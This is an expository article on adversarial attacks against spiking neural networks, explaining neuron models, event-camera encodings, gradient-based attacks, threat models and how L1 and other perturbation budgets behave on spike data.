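# Adversarial examples for spiking neural networks: threat models and the L1 perturbation budget

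## Spiking networks, their inputs and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained neural network misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker may usually lighten or darken each pixel up to a small fixed limit. The units of a spiking neural network (SNN), unlike those of an ordinary network, exchange pulses called spikes. Each unit keeps an internal voltage over time and sends a spike when that voltage passes a threshold, so its output at any moment is 0 or 1. Engineers build SNNs mainly to save power, since specialised ("neuromorphic") chips do little work while no spikes arrive. SNNs are well suited to input from event cameras, also called dynamic vision sensors (DVS), whose pixels signal changes in brightness as they happen instead of capturing whole frames.

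The pixel rule fits event-camera data badly, because each event has a place, a time and a sign but no brightness value to change by two per cent. An attacker can insert an event, delete one or shift one in time, and a perturbation budget (the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated measure) has to define how much each of these counts. One common measure, L1, adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. Work on spiking networks uses it for three different quantities: the total change in pixel intensity, the number of events an attacker adds or removes, and the total time by which spikes are moved.

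### One neuron, step by step

The most common unit in trained SNNs is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg, timed the twitch, and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor. Input charges the capacitor, and the charge drains through the resistor unless more input arrives.

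Software runs the neuron in discrete time steps. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, use a standard form, which for a single neuron reads

$$u[t] = \tau\,u[t-1]\,(1-s[t-1]) + \sum_j w_j x_j[t] + b, \qquad s[t] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u[t]\ge V_{\text{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the voltage, $x_j[t]$ is 1 if input $j$ spikes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight of that connection, $b$ is a constant, and $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold. At each step, the neuron keeps a fraction $\tau$ (between 0 and 1) of its old voltage and adds its weighted inputs. If the sum reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike, and the factor $(1-s[t-1])$ resets the neuron at the next step by removing the old voltage.

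Take a neuron with one input, $\tau = 0.8$, a weight of 0.5, $b = 0$ and a threshold of 1. Two recordings each contain three input spikes and differ only in when the last spike arrives.

| Step | Input, original | Voltage | Output | Input, last spike delayed | Voltage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.720 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 | 0 |
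| 4 | 1 | 1.076 | 1 | 0 | 0.576 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 1 | 0.961 | 0 |

A delay of one step removes the output spike because the voltage leaks a little further before the last input arrives, and the sum falls just short of the threshold. Both recordings contain the same number of input spikes, so a check that only counts them would not detect the change.

Some models use a "soft" reset, which subtracts the threshold from the voltage instead of setting it to zero. Others use an integrate-and-fire neuron without the leak ($\tau = 1$), in which, as Eshraghian and colleagues point out, an input from ten seconds ago weighs as much as one from a second ago. Low-power chips often use this leakless version because it saves a multiplication. In a full network, the output spikes of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the predicted class is usually the one whose output neuron fires most often.

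### From pictures and events to network input

A photograph has no time axis, so the encoding has to supply one. *Direct coding* feeds the same real-valued image to the network at each of $T$ time steps, and the first layer produces the spikes. In *rate coding*, which many papers call Poisson coding, a pixel of intensity $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, emits a spike at each step with probability $x$. Over ten steps, a pixel of intensity 0.7 produces seven spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a second run on the same image gives a different pattern. *Time-to-first-spike coding* gives a bright pixel an early spike and a dark one a late spike or none. That one spike carries the pixel's whole value, so shifting it in time changes the encoded brightness. In the experience of Eshraghian and colleagues, rate codes lose less accuracy than latency codes, which include time-to-first-spike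 coding, though any such conversion loses information.

An event camera produces spikes without conversion. Yao, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, give the rule for a single pixel, which fires when

$$|L(x,y,t) - L(x,y,t-\Delta t)| \ge C,$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of the brightness at position $(x,y)$, $\Delta t$ is the time since that pixel's last event, and $C$ is the contrast threshold of the camera. The event carries a sign (its polarity): $+1$ if the pixel became brighter, $-1$ if darker. The raw recording is a list of entries $(x, y, t, p)$ with times in microseconds, and one sample can hold hundreds of thousands of them.

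Few networks take that list directly as input. Software usually divides the recording into $T$ time bins and fills a grid of size $T \times 2 \times H \times W$, with one cell for each combination of bin, sign, row and column. An integer grid stores the number of events in each cell, while a binary grid stores 1 if the cell has any events and 0 otherwise. If a pixel records brightening at 2, 4 and 9 milliseconds and each bin lasts 5 milliseconds, the integer grid stores 2 and 1, the binary grid stores 1 and 1, and neither keeps the exact times.

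One reason to accept the cruder version is that most neuromorphic processors take only binary spikes, though a few, such as Tianjic and Intel's Loihi 2, handle inputs of several bits (Lun et al., 2025, *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*). The two grids are also identical when the bins are short enough that no cell receives more than one event. *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* (Büchel et al., 2022) cuts 300-millisecond recordings into 60 bins and caps each cell at one event.

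Four collections of recordings recur in the attack literature.

| Dataset | Content | Grid per time bin |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | handwritten digits, 60,000 training and 10,000 test recordings | 2 × 34 × 34 |
| DVS-Gesture | 11 hand and arm gestures, 1,063 training and 288 test recordings | 2 × 128 × 128 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 10,000 small photographs in 10 classes, converted to events | 2 × 128 × 128 |
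| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | spoken digits, passed through a simulated cochlea | sound channels instead of pixels |

Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, made N-MNIST by moving an event camera in front of still pictures of digits, because a stationary event camera records almost nothing from a still picture. The timing of events in N-MNIST therefore reflects the camera's motion and carries little information about the digit. In DVS-Gesture, timing can help distinguish the gestures, because clockwise and counterclockwise arm circles can cover the same pixels in a different order.

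The number of bins also determines how many cells the attacker can change. With the ten bins that Yu and colleagues use, an N-MNIST recording has 23,120 cells and a DVS-Gesture recording has 327,680. With the 60 bins that Büchel and colleagues use, an N-MNIST recording has 138,720. A budget of a hundred changed cells is a different fraction of the input in each case, so two papers may not be comparable even if they use the same dataset.

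### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training adjusts the weights of a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and a change $\delta$, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

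The budget is $\varepsilon$, and $p$ specifies how the perturbation's size is measured. In *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) seek the smallest $\|\delta\|_p$ for which $f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$, instead of fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance.

Researchers report different measures for the two formulations. With a fixed budget, they report either the attack success rate or the robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, usually counting only inputs the network first got right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still gets right under attack. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and an attack overturns 80% of those, its robust accuracy is 18%. A search for the smallest change gives a typical perturbation size. Readers also need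 the success rate, because an attack that succeeds only on easy inputs will have a small typical perturbation.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) handles the fixed-budget problem in one step. It works with the L-infinity budget, under which no single entry may change by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y))\big).$$

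The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If three pixels have gradients of 1.5, −0.02 and 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, they move by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. Clipping then keeps the pixel values in the valid range. The loss is not a linear function of the input, but if it were, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel would raise it more.

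Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for the curvature by taking many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computing a new gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y))\big).$$

The projection operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Many implementations start from a random point inside the budget.

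Both methods need a gradient with respect to the input, but the spike threshold interferes with computing it. The chain rule multiplies derivatives backward through every layer and time step, and each product includes the derivative of a spike with respect to the voltage. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. The neuron in the delayed recording above ended at a voltage of 0.961. Raising that to 0.97 leaves the output at 0, so the derivative is zero, and so is every product that contains it. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient how close the neuron came to firing.

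The remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network runs forward with its hard threshold as before. On the way back, the software replaces the missing derivative with that of a smooth curve, for example a sigmoid centred on the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \leftarrow \frac{e^{V_{\text{th}}-u}}{(1+e^{V_{\text{th}}-u})^2}.$$

At a voltage of 0.961 this comes to about 0.25, and the attacker now has a direction to follow.

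*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that surrogate gradients are in general not the gradient of any surrogate loss. This corrects Neftci and colleagues, who had suggested thinking of a surrogate gradient as the true gradient of a smoothed, "virtual" loss. The paper does find a theoretical basis for surrogate gradients in networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that depends on the voltage. In deterministic networks, they remain an approximation that works well in practice.

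The approximation matters more to an attacker than in training. A finished network runs without its surrogate, so someone who has copied every weight may still not know which curve the developers used. According to Lun and colleagues, a curve that is too sharp leaves most gradients at zero, and one that is too flat gives gradients that no longer reflect how the loss changes. A failed attack on an SNN is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust, since the attacker may have picked a bad curve.

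Binary inputs cause a separate difficulty because gradients are real numbers. Adding 0.03 to a cell that must hold 0 or 1 produces an invalid input, and rounding it restores the original. Liang and colleagues also found that the whole input gradient can be zero, which prevents the attack from starting. According to Yu and colleagues, most attacks on binary grids rank the cells using gradients or a similar score, then flip as many of the top-ranked cells as the budget allows.

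### What a threat model has to state

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. A threat model specifies these conditions by stating what the attacker knows, wants and can modify, and how large the modifications may be.

Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or must work from a stand-in. Relying on outputs is slow. Liang and colleagues estimate that a trial-and-error attack on spikes needs one run of the network for each candidate change in every round. If every cell of a ten-bin N-MNIST grid is a candidate, that is 23,120 runs per round, while a gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on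 Spiking Neural Network for Time Series Data* (Hutchins, Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses two ordinary networks as stand-ins for the spiking one. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate model, a term unrelated to "surrogate gradient".

A threat model includes the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular class. For a targeted attack, FGSM subtracts the sign of the loss gradient for the target class instead of adding the sign of the gradient for the correct label. Targeted attacks are harder, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks. Some attacks aim to increase energy use instead of causing misclassification. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) deals with these "sponge" attacks on spiking networks, for which low energy use is the main reason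 to build one.

*Scope.* Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, but a universal perturbation has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. Büchel and colleagues built universal patches for DVS-Gesture by placing one block of events at random positions in many training recordings and optimising it until the network assigned the recordings to the target class. Such a patch suits an attacker who cannot know what the camera will record.

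An attacker could intervene at several points between the world and the network's first layer. Each *point of access* allows some changes and rules out others, whatever the perturbation budget.

| Point of access | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | light and objects in front of the camera | direct deletion or retiming of one chosen event |
| Sensor | camera settings such as the contrast threshold, and the read-out | the scene itself |
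| Event list | the place, time and sign of any event; insertion and deletion | the way the software later bins the events |
| Binned grid | the content of any cell | the time of an event within its bin |
| Encoded spikes | any spike of any pixel at any step | values other than 0 and 1 |
| Image before encoding | pixel intensities | single spikes |

When a system converts a photograph to spikes by rate coding, an attacker who can alter only the photograph controls only the spike probabilities. Brightening a pixel by 8/255, a typical limit for image attacks, adds an average of 0.3 spikes over ten time steps, and whether and when an extra spike appears is random. An attacker who can alter the encoded spikes can switch on a particular pixel at a particular step. Under direct coding, an attacker who alters the photograph faces no randomness, but the same change repeats at every time step.

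Event recordings show a similar gap between the list and the grid, and a single change to one may not be a single change to the other. If five events share a cell of a binary grid, turning that cell from 1 to 0 takes one flip on the grid but five deletions in the list. Inserting a sixth event in that cell is one edit to the list and leaves the grid unchanged. Reversing an event's sign is also one edit to the list, but it can change two cells of the grid because each sign has its own channel.

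Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* that moving an event within its time bin leaves an integer grid unchanged, because the move subtracts one from a sum and adds one to the same sum. If each bin spans eight finer time slots, seven eighths of the independent ways to redistribute events leave the grid unchanged. Such moves have no effect on a network that reads only this grid, but they can cause errors in a network that reads the finer slots. A detector that inspects only the coarse grid receives identical data before and after the attack.

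An attacker may also know everything about the grid but be unable to change it. Yao and colleagues argue that deployed systems often build the grid internally and accept only raw events, so even a white-box attacker could not submit an altered grid. They therefore attack the list of events. Lee and Myung (2022), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-Based Data*, also alter events directly, by shifting the times of existing events and adding new ones.

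Büchel and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they moved their attacks to hardware. They computed the attacks on a binned grid in simulation, but their neuromorphic chip takes a stream of timed events. They therefore compared the original and attacked grids, turned each newly filled cell into an event and added it to the original list. They ignored removals, which were rare (one for every 28 additions on N-MNIST). The shortcut is reasonable at that ratio, but the chip received a slightly different perturbation from the one optimised in simulation, and an attack that relied on deletions would not have worked after the conversion.

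An attacker in front of the camera has the least control. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* describes an attack with specially designed light pulses, meant to go unnoticed, that disrupt the timing of the sensor's output. The attacker chooses when and where to shine the light, and each pixel's contrast rule determines which events follow. A budget in events can describe the outcome of such an attack, but the attacker cannot directly set the number of events.

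## What L1, L0, L2 and L-infinity budgets measure on spike data

A perturbation $\delta$ has one number for each entry of the input, and a budget needs a single number for the whole. Four measures are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \ne 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

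L1 has three senses, depending on whether it is taken over the pixels of an image, the cells of an event grid, or a list of time shifts with one entry per spike, as in the timing attack of Yu and colleagues.

### Binary grids

If every cell holds 0 or 1, a valid change to a cell can only be −1, 0 or +1. Each of these numbers has an absolute value equal to its square, so an attack that flips $k$ cells, with $k \ge 1$, has

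$$\|\delta\|_0 = \|\delta\|_1 = k,\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{k},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1.$$

An L0 budget of 100, an L1 budget of 100 and an L2 budget of 10 therefore permit the same attacks. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* makes the same point about binary event data, where any such constraint amounts to a limit on the number of flips.

Unlike the other three budgets, an L-infinity budget permits no flips if its radius is below 1 and every possible grid if its radius is 1 or more, including an empty grid and one with a spike in every cell. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-Based Vision*, ran projected gradient descent on binary recordings with an L-infinity limit of 1.5, which therefore did not restrict the attack's binary output. Their perturbations stayed small because a later step flips cells one at a time,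 starting with those the attack had pushed most strongly, and stops at the first misclassification.

Moving a spike to another time bin empties one cell of the grid and fills another. This change has an L1 size of 2 whether the spike moves by one bin or forty, so an ordinary L1 budget does not limit how far a spike can move.

The equality of L0 and L1 also depends on each entry having only two possible values. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu, 2025) trains networks whose input spikes can be −1, 0 or +1. Turning a −1 into a +1 changes one entry by 2, so the change has an L0 size of 1 and an L1 size of 2. The paper limits its attacks by L0, so reversing a spike uses no more of the budget than deleting one. The same happens when software stores the sign of a camera event as +1 or −1 in one channel instead of using two channels.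 Reversing an event's sign then has an L0 size of 1 instead of 2, while the L1 size is 2 in both layouts.

### Integer grids

When a cell can hold any count, the four measures can all differ. Adding five events to one cell gives an L0 of 1 and an L1, L2 and L-infinity of 5. Adding one event to each of five cells gives an L0 and L1 of 5, an L2 of √5 (about 2.24) and an L-infinity of 1.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
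|---|---|---|---|---|
| five events in one cell | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| one event in each of five cells | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |

Only L1 equals the number of added events in both rows. An attacker with an L0 budget would prefer the first pattern, and could add a thousand events to one cell without using more of the budget than a single event would. The second pattern uses less of an L-infinity budget, and a radius of 1 lets the attacker add an event to every cell, for a total of 23,120 extra events on a ten-bin N-MNIST recording.

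L-infinity is the usual choice for integer grids. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* uses it for integer frames and still images, and uses L0 for binary frames. Yu and colleagues describe the same division as common practice. Using L-infinity lets researchers reuse image attacks without modification. But a radius below one event produces fractional counts, so the attack tests the network on inputs that no camera can output.

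L1 on an integer grid also misses some edits, because it measures only the net change in each cell. Moving an event within its time bin, for example, has an L1 size of zero. The grid's L1 size is therefore a lower limit on the number of edits to the event list.

### Why L1 is convenient

L0 and L1 agree on binary data but differ at the fractional points between valid inputs, which gradient methods pass through. Suppose two perturbations each add one spike, in different cells. Their average adds half a spike to both cells, so its L0 size is 2 but its L1 size is still 1. Unlike the set of perturbations within an L0 budget, the set within an L1 budget is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. An attacker can search a convex set in small steps without leaving it.

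The lack of convexity also makes robustness harder to prove. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) computes upper and lower limits on every voltage in a network, starting from cells whose value the attacker may change. For spike input, those cells have to be chosen first, so the guarantee holds for the chosen cells but not for every set of the same size, a limitation stated in the paper. Checking every set is infeasible because there are about $2\times10^{28}$ ways to choose 10 cells out of 3,072.

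Replacing L0 with L1 usually changes the problem, since the best fractional perturbation may be far from any valid one. On binary data with a linear loss, it changes nothing. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at cell $i$ and let $k$ be a whole number. The relaxed problem is

$$\max_\delta \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1,\qquad \sum_i|\delta_i| \le k.$$

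The first constraint, called the box constraint, leaves each cell only one direction in which to move. An empty cell can only go up and a full cell can only go down. Let $a_i$, between 0 and 1, be how far cell $i$ moves toward its opposite value, so that $\delta_i = (1-2x_i)\,a_i$. The problem becomes

$$\max_a \sum_i r_i\,a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_i a_i\le k,\qquad\text{where } r_i=(1-2x_i)\,g_i.$$

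Here $r_i$ is the gain in loss from completely flipping cell $i$. A unit of movement uses the same amount of budget in every cell, so the attacker should completely flip the cell with the highest gain, then move to the next highest. Moving budget from a cell with a lower gain to an unfinished cell with a higher one never reduces the total gain. Since $k$ is a whole number and each complete flip uses exactly one unit, the budget runs out at the end of a flip. If fewer than $k$ cells have a positive gain, the attacker leaves the rest of the budget unused.

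The relaxed problem thus has a solution made only of whole flips. Its candidates include every valid attack of at most $k$ flips, so this solution is also the best valid attack. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu prove the discrete part of this result, that the $k$ flips with the highest feasible gains are optimal under an L0 limit at each time step. By the exchange argument, allowing fractional changes does not improve on these flips.

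### A six-cell example

Suppose the grid has six cells and the attacker may flip two.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value $x_i$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient $g_i$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gain from a flip $r_i$ | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gradients largest in magnitude are in cells 1 and 4, but neither cell can change in the direction that raises the loss. Cell 1 would have to go up and is already full, while cell 4 would have to go down and is already empty. An attacker who ranked cells by gradient size and flipped these two would lower the predicted loss by 1.6. Ranking by feasible gain selects cells 2 and 3 instead, and flipping them adds one spike, removes another and raises the loss by 1.1. Spreading the same budget as half-flips over cells 2, 3, 5 and 6 would raise the loss by only 0.7.

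With an L1 budget of 2.5, the best relaxed solution would no longer match the best whole-flip attack, because it would include half a flip of cell 5. With an L2 budget, the two differ even at a whole number of flips. The L2 budget for two flips is $\sqrt2$, and the best relaxed perturbation within it moves cells 2, 3, 5 and 6 by 1, 0.91, 0.37 and 0.18. Its predicted gain is 1.15, more than any two-flip attack can reach.

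### Why real attacks still round

The loss of a real network is not linear, and spiking makes the linear forecast especially unreliable. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 may have two silent inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. Flipping either input alone raises the voltage to 0.5 and produces no spike, but flipping both triggers one. A linear forecast nevertheless assigns half of the joint effect to each flip. The $k$ best flips according to the gradient at the original input may therefore differ noticeably from the $k$ most effective flips. Dipu and colleagues recompute the gradient periodically during their attack, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

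A search for the smallest perturbation can return a fractional change even when the loss is linear. If the attacker in the six-cell example needs a gain of 0.8, the smallest L1 solution flips cell 2 completely and moves cell 3 by 0.4. Rounding 0.4 down to 0 leaves the gain at 0.6, so the attack fails. Rounding it up to 1 gives a valid attack with two flips, compared with an L1 size of 1.4 for the fractional solution.

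Rounding after every step can erase small updates. If each step moves an empty cell by 0.03, the cell returns to 0 every time. Büchel and colleagues avoid this by keeping a continuous copy of the input. They compute each gradient on the rounded version, so that the network receives valid spikes, and apply the update to the continuous copy. After 17 steps the cell has reached 0.51 and rounds to 1. SpikeFool, the L1-based attack in their later paper, *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision*, does round at every iteration, but it sets a minimum size for the changes so that rounding doesn't erase them.

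### Intensities under rate coding

A photograph has real-valued pixels, and an L1 budget on them limits the total change in brightness. Rate coding gives that total a second meaning in spikes. To encode a pixel of intensity $x_i$ at one time step, the software can draw a random number $u_i$ evenly from 0 to 1 and emit a spike if $u_i < x_i$. Now encode the perturbed pixel, $x_i+\delta_i$, with the same $u_i$. The two results differ only if $u_i$ lands between the old intensity and the new one, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|$. Adding up over all pixels gives

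$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z' - z\|_0 = \sum_i |\delta_i| = \|\delta\|_1,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the spikes of the clean and the perturbed image at that step.

The L1 size of the image perturbation is thus the expected number of changed spikes per time step. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1, another by 0.2 and darkens a third by 0.05, the L1 size is 0.35, and an average of 3.5 spikes change over ten steps. All the changes are spikes added at brightened pixels or removed at darkened ones. No other way of pairing the random draws gives a smaller expected number, because each pixel's average spike rate changes by $|\delta_i|$ and its two encodings must differ at least that often.

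Liang, Xu and colleagues use the same method to relate image budgets to spike budgets. They let each pixel vary within an interval of width $\varepsilon$ and encode both ends of the interval with one random map. Each cell then differs between the two encodings with probability $\varepsilon$, so an interval of width 0.2 makes a fifth of the cells uncertain on average. They therefore treat an L-infinity limit on the image as equivalent to an L0 limit on the spikes. The equivalence holds for the average number of changed spikes, but an attacker who edits the image and one who edits the encoded spikes are not equally strong, because only the second can choose which time steps to change.

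Separate random draws give a very different count. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu calculate the expected number of differing spikes when the clean and perturbed images have independent encodings:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z'-z\|_0 = 2\sum_i x_i(1-x_i) + \sum_i \delta_i(1-2x_i).$$

The first term remains even without an attack. It averages 994 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 intensity values each, so nearly a third of the spikes at any step differ between two encodings of the same picture.

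The paper takes the absolute value of the second term as the number of flips that corresponds to an image attack. At the common L-infinity limit of 8/255, this is about 10 flips per step, whereas encoding with shared random numbers allows up to 96 at the same limit. The first figure is lower because the second term can be positive or negative, so pixels cancel out. Brightening a dark pixel makes two independent encodings disagree more often, while brightening a bright one makes them disagree less often. For a pixel of intensity 0.5, the term is zero however large the change. The term measures how much the attack changes the disagreement between noisy encodings, and it understates how many spikes the attack changes. Comparing 10 flips per step with an image attack at 8/255 therefore gives the spike attacker a tight budget.

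*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) proves a robustness guarantee for image perturbations measured in L1, with a radius of at most 0.5. In an 8-bit image, a radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by 127 levels, or 127 values to change by one level each. After the image is encoded into spikes, this corresponds to an average of half a change per time step.

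### L1 on ordinary image classifiers

Image research adopted L-infinity and L2 for reasons that have little to do with spikes. An L-infinity limit keeps the change to every pixel small, so the change is usually hard to see, and the attacker can enforce the limit by clipping each pixel separately. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so L2 suits methods that look for the nearest misclassified point. L2 also suits randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, because Gaussian noise gives a provable robustness radius in L2.

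If the loss is linear and pixel values have no limits, FGSM is the best L-infinity attack, and the best L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under the same assumptions, the best L1 attack uses its whole budget on the pixel with the steepest gradient, so L1 attacks tend to make large changes in few places.

The elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *EAD* (2018), combines the last two. It minimises

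$$c\,f(x) + \beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $f$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and $c$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any pixel that has moved by no more than $\beta$ to its original value and pulls every other pixel back by $\beta$. Small changes disappear and large ones survive. With $\beta=0$ the attack reduces to an earlier one based on L2 alone.

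Croce and Hein's *Mind the Box* (2021) showed that earlier L1 attacks were weaker because they ignored the limits on pixel values, known as the box, so defences that had withstood them looked better than they were. Suppose the L1 budget is 12 and the pixel with the largest gradient has an intensity of 0.4. Adding the whole budget to that pixel and then clipping it to 1 leaves a change of only 0.6, and the other 11.4 is lost. An attack that handles the budget and the box together would raise that pixel to 1, then move on to other pixels until it had used all 12. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu cite the paper's finding as the inspiration for treating the two constraints jointly in their spike attack. Ignoring the box would be worse on binary data, where half of all directions lead out of it, as they did for cells 1 and 4 above.

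A budget in one measure has no exact equivalent in another, so a network can be robust under one and fragile under the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L1 size of $3{,}072\times 8/255\approx 96.4$ and an L2 size of about 1.74. An L1 ball (the set of all perturbations within an L1 budget) therefore needs a radius of 96.4 to contain the whole L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. An L1 ball that large also contains attacks that switch 96 values from black to full brightness, which exceed the L-infinity limit. An L1 radius of 12, which Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, covers uniform changes of only about one grey level per value.

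### How often spiking-network papers use L1

Work on spiking networks rarely uses explicit L1 budgets. For images, the default is L-infinity. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, use limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, as work on ordinary classifiers does. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) also limits the L-infinity size. For binary spikes, the default is L0. Although their guarantee is in L1, even Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) generate the adversarial images for training under an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

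When L1 appears on event data, it tends to be a penalty rather than a hard limit on the attacker. Yao and colleagues add $\lambda\|\Delta E^*\|_1$ to the quantity their attack minimises, where $\Delta E^*$ is the change to the recording, written out as a full grid. Each changed event adds $\lambda$ to that quantity, so the attack can keep making changes as long as they reduce the other terms by more. They therefore also keep the total number of events between a lower and an upper bound, because a recording with far too many or too few events would be easy to spot. These bounds do not replace the L1 term, because an attack that deletes 1,000 events and inserts 1,000 others leaves the total unchanged but has an L1 size of 2,000.

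Researchers rarely call a budget L1, but they may use one more often than the name appears, because every L0 budget on a binary grid is also an L1 budget of the same size. Results under one therefore hold under the other. The two budgets can differ on integer grids, signed spikes and pixel intensities.

### Normalised budgets

A plain count of changed events does not reflect the recording's length, the number of events it contains or how noticeable the changes are. The energy attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* shows how much length and event count matter. The paper sets no hard limit on flips and reports how many the optimisation made.

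| Dataset | Length | Cells in grid | Flips per input | Share of cells | Flips per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 300 ms | 693,600 | 5,494 | 0.8% | 18 |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | 1,000 ms | 175,000 | 2,167 | 1.2% | 2 |
| DVS-Gesture | 1,450 ms | 47,513,600 | 54,569 | 0.11% | 38 |

The gesture perturbation is the largest of the three by raw count but by far the smallest as a share of cells, and neither ranking is obviously right.

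The share of cells is easier to misuse because it depends on the bin width. The N-MNIST grid in the table has one-millisecond bins; with five-millisecond bins it would have 138,720 cells, and 5,494 flips would be 4% of them instead of 0.8%. Liang, Xu and colleagues define their L0 limit as a fraction of grid size, so the same fraction permits more changes on a finer grid.

Dividing by the number of events avoids that problem. Dipu and colleagues allow their attacker to move a fixed share of the events, for example 10%, which is 300 in a recording of 3,000. They measure the visible change separately, as

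$$D_A = \frac{\|A(X')-A(X)\|_1}{\|A(X)\|_1},$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the clean and attacked recordings and $A$ adds up the events in coarse time windows. The denominator is the number of events in the clean recording. Deleting every event gives a value of 1. An event that moves from one window to another counts twice, once where it disappears and once where it arrives, so moving 10% of the events gives at most 0.2.

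A budget set as a percentage of the event count also grows with events that have nothing to do with the class. If a busy background multiplies the event count by ten, a 10% budget grows tenfold too, even though the hand making the gesture produces no more events. The attacker can then use the entire budget on the hand. It is safer to report the raw count, the number of events in the clean recording and the bin width together, so that readers can calculate any of the ratios.

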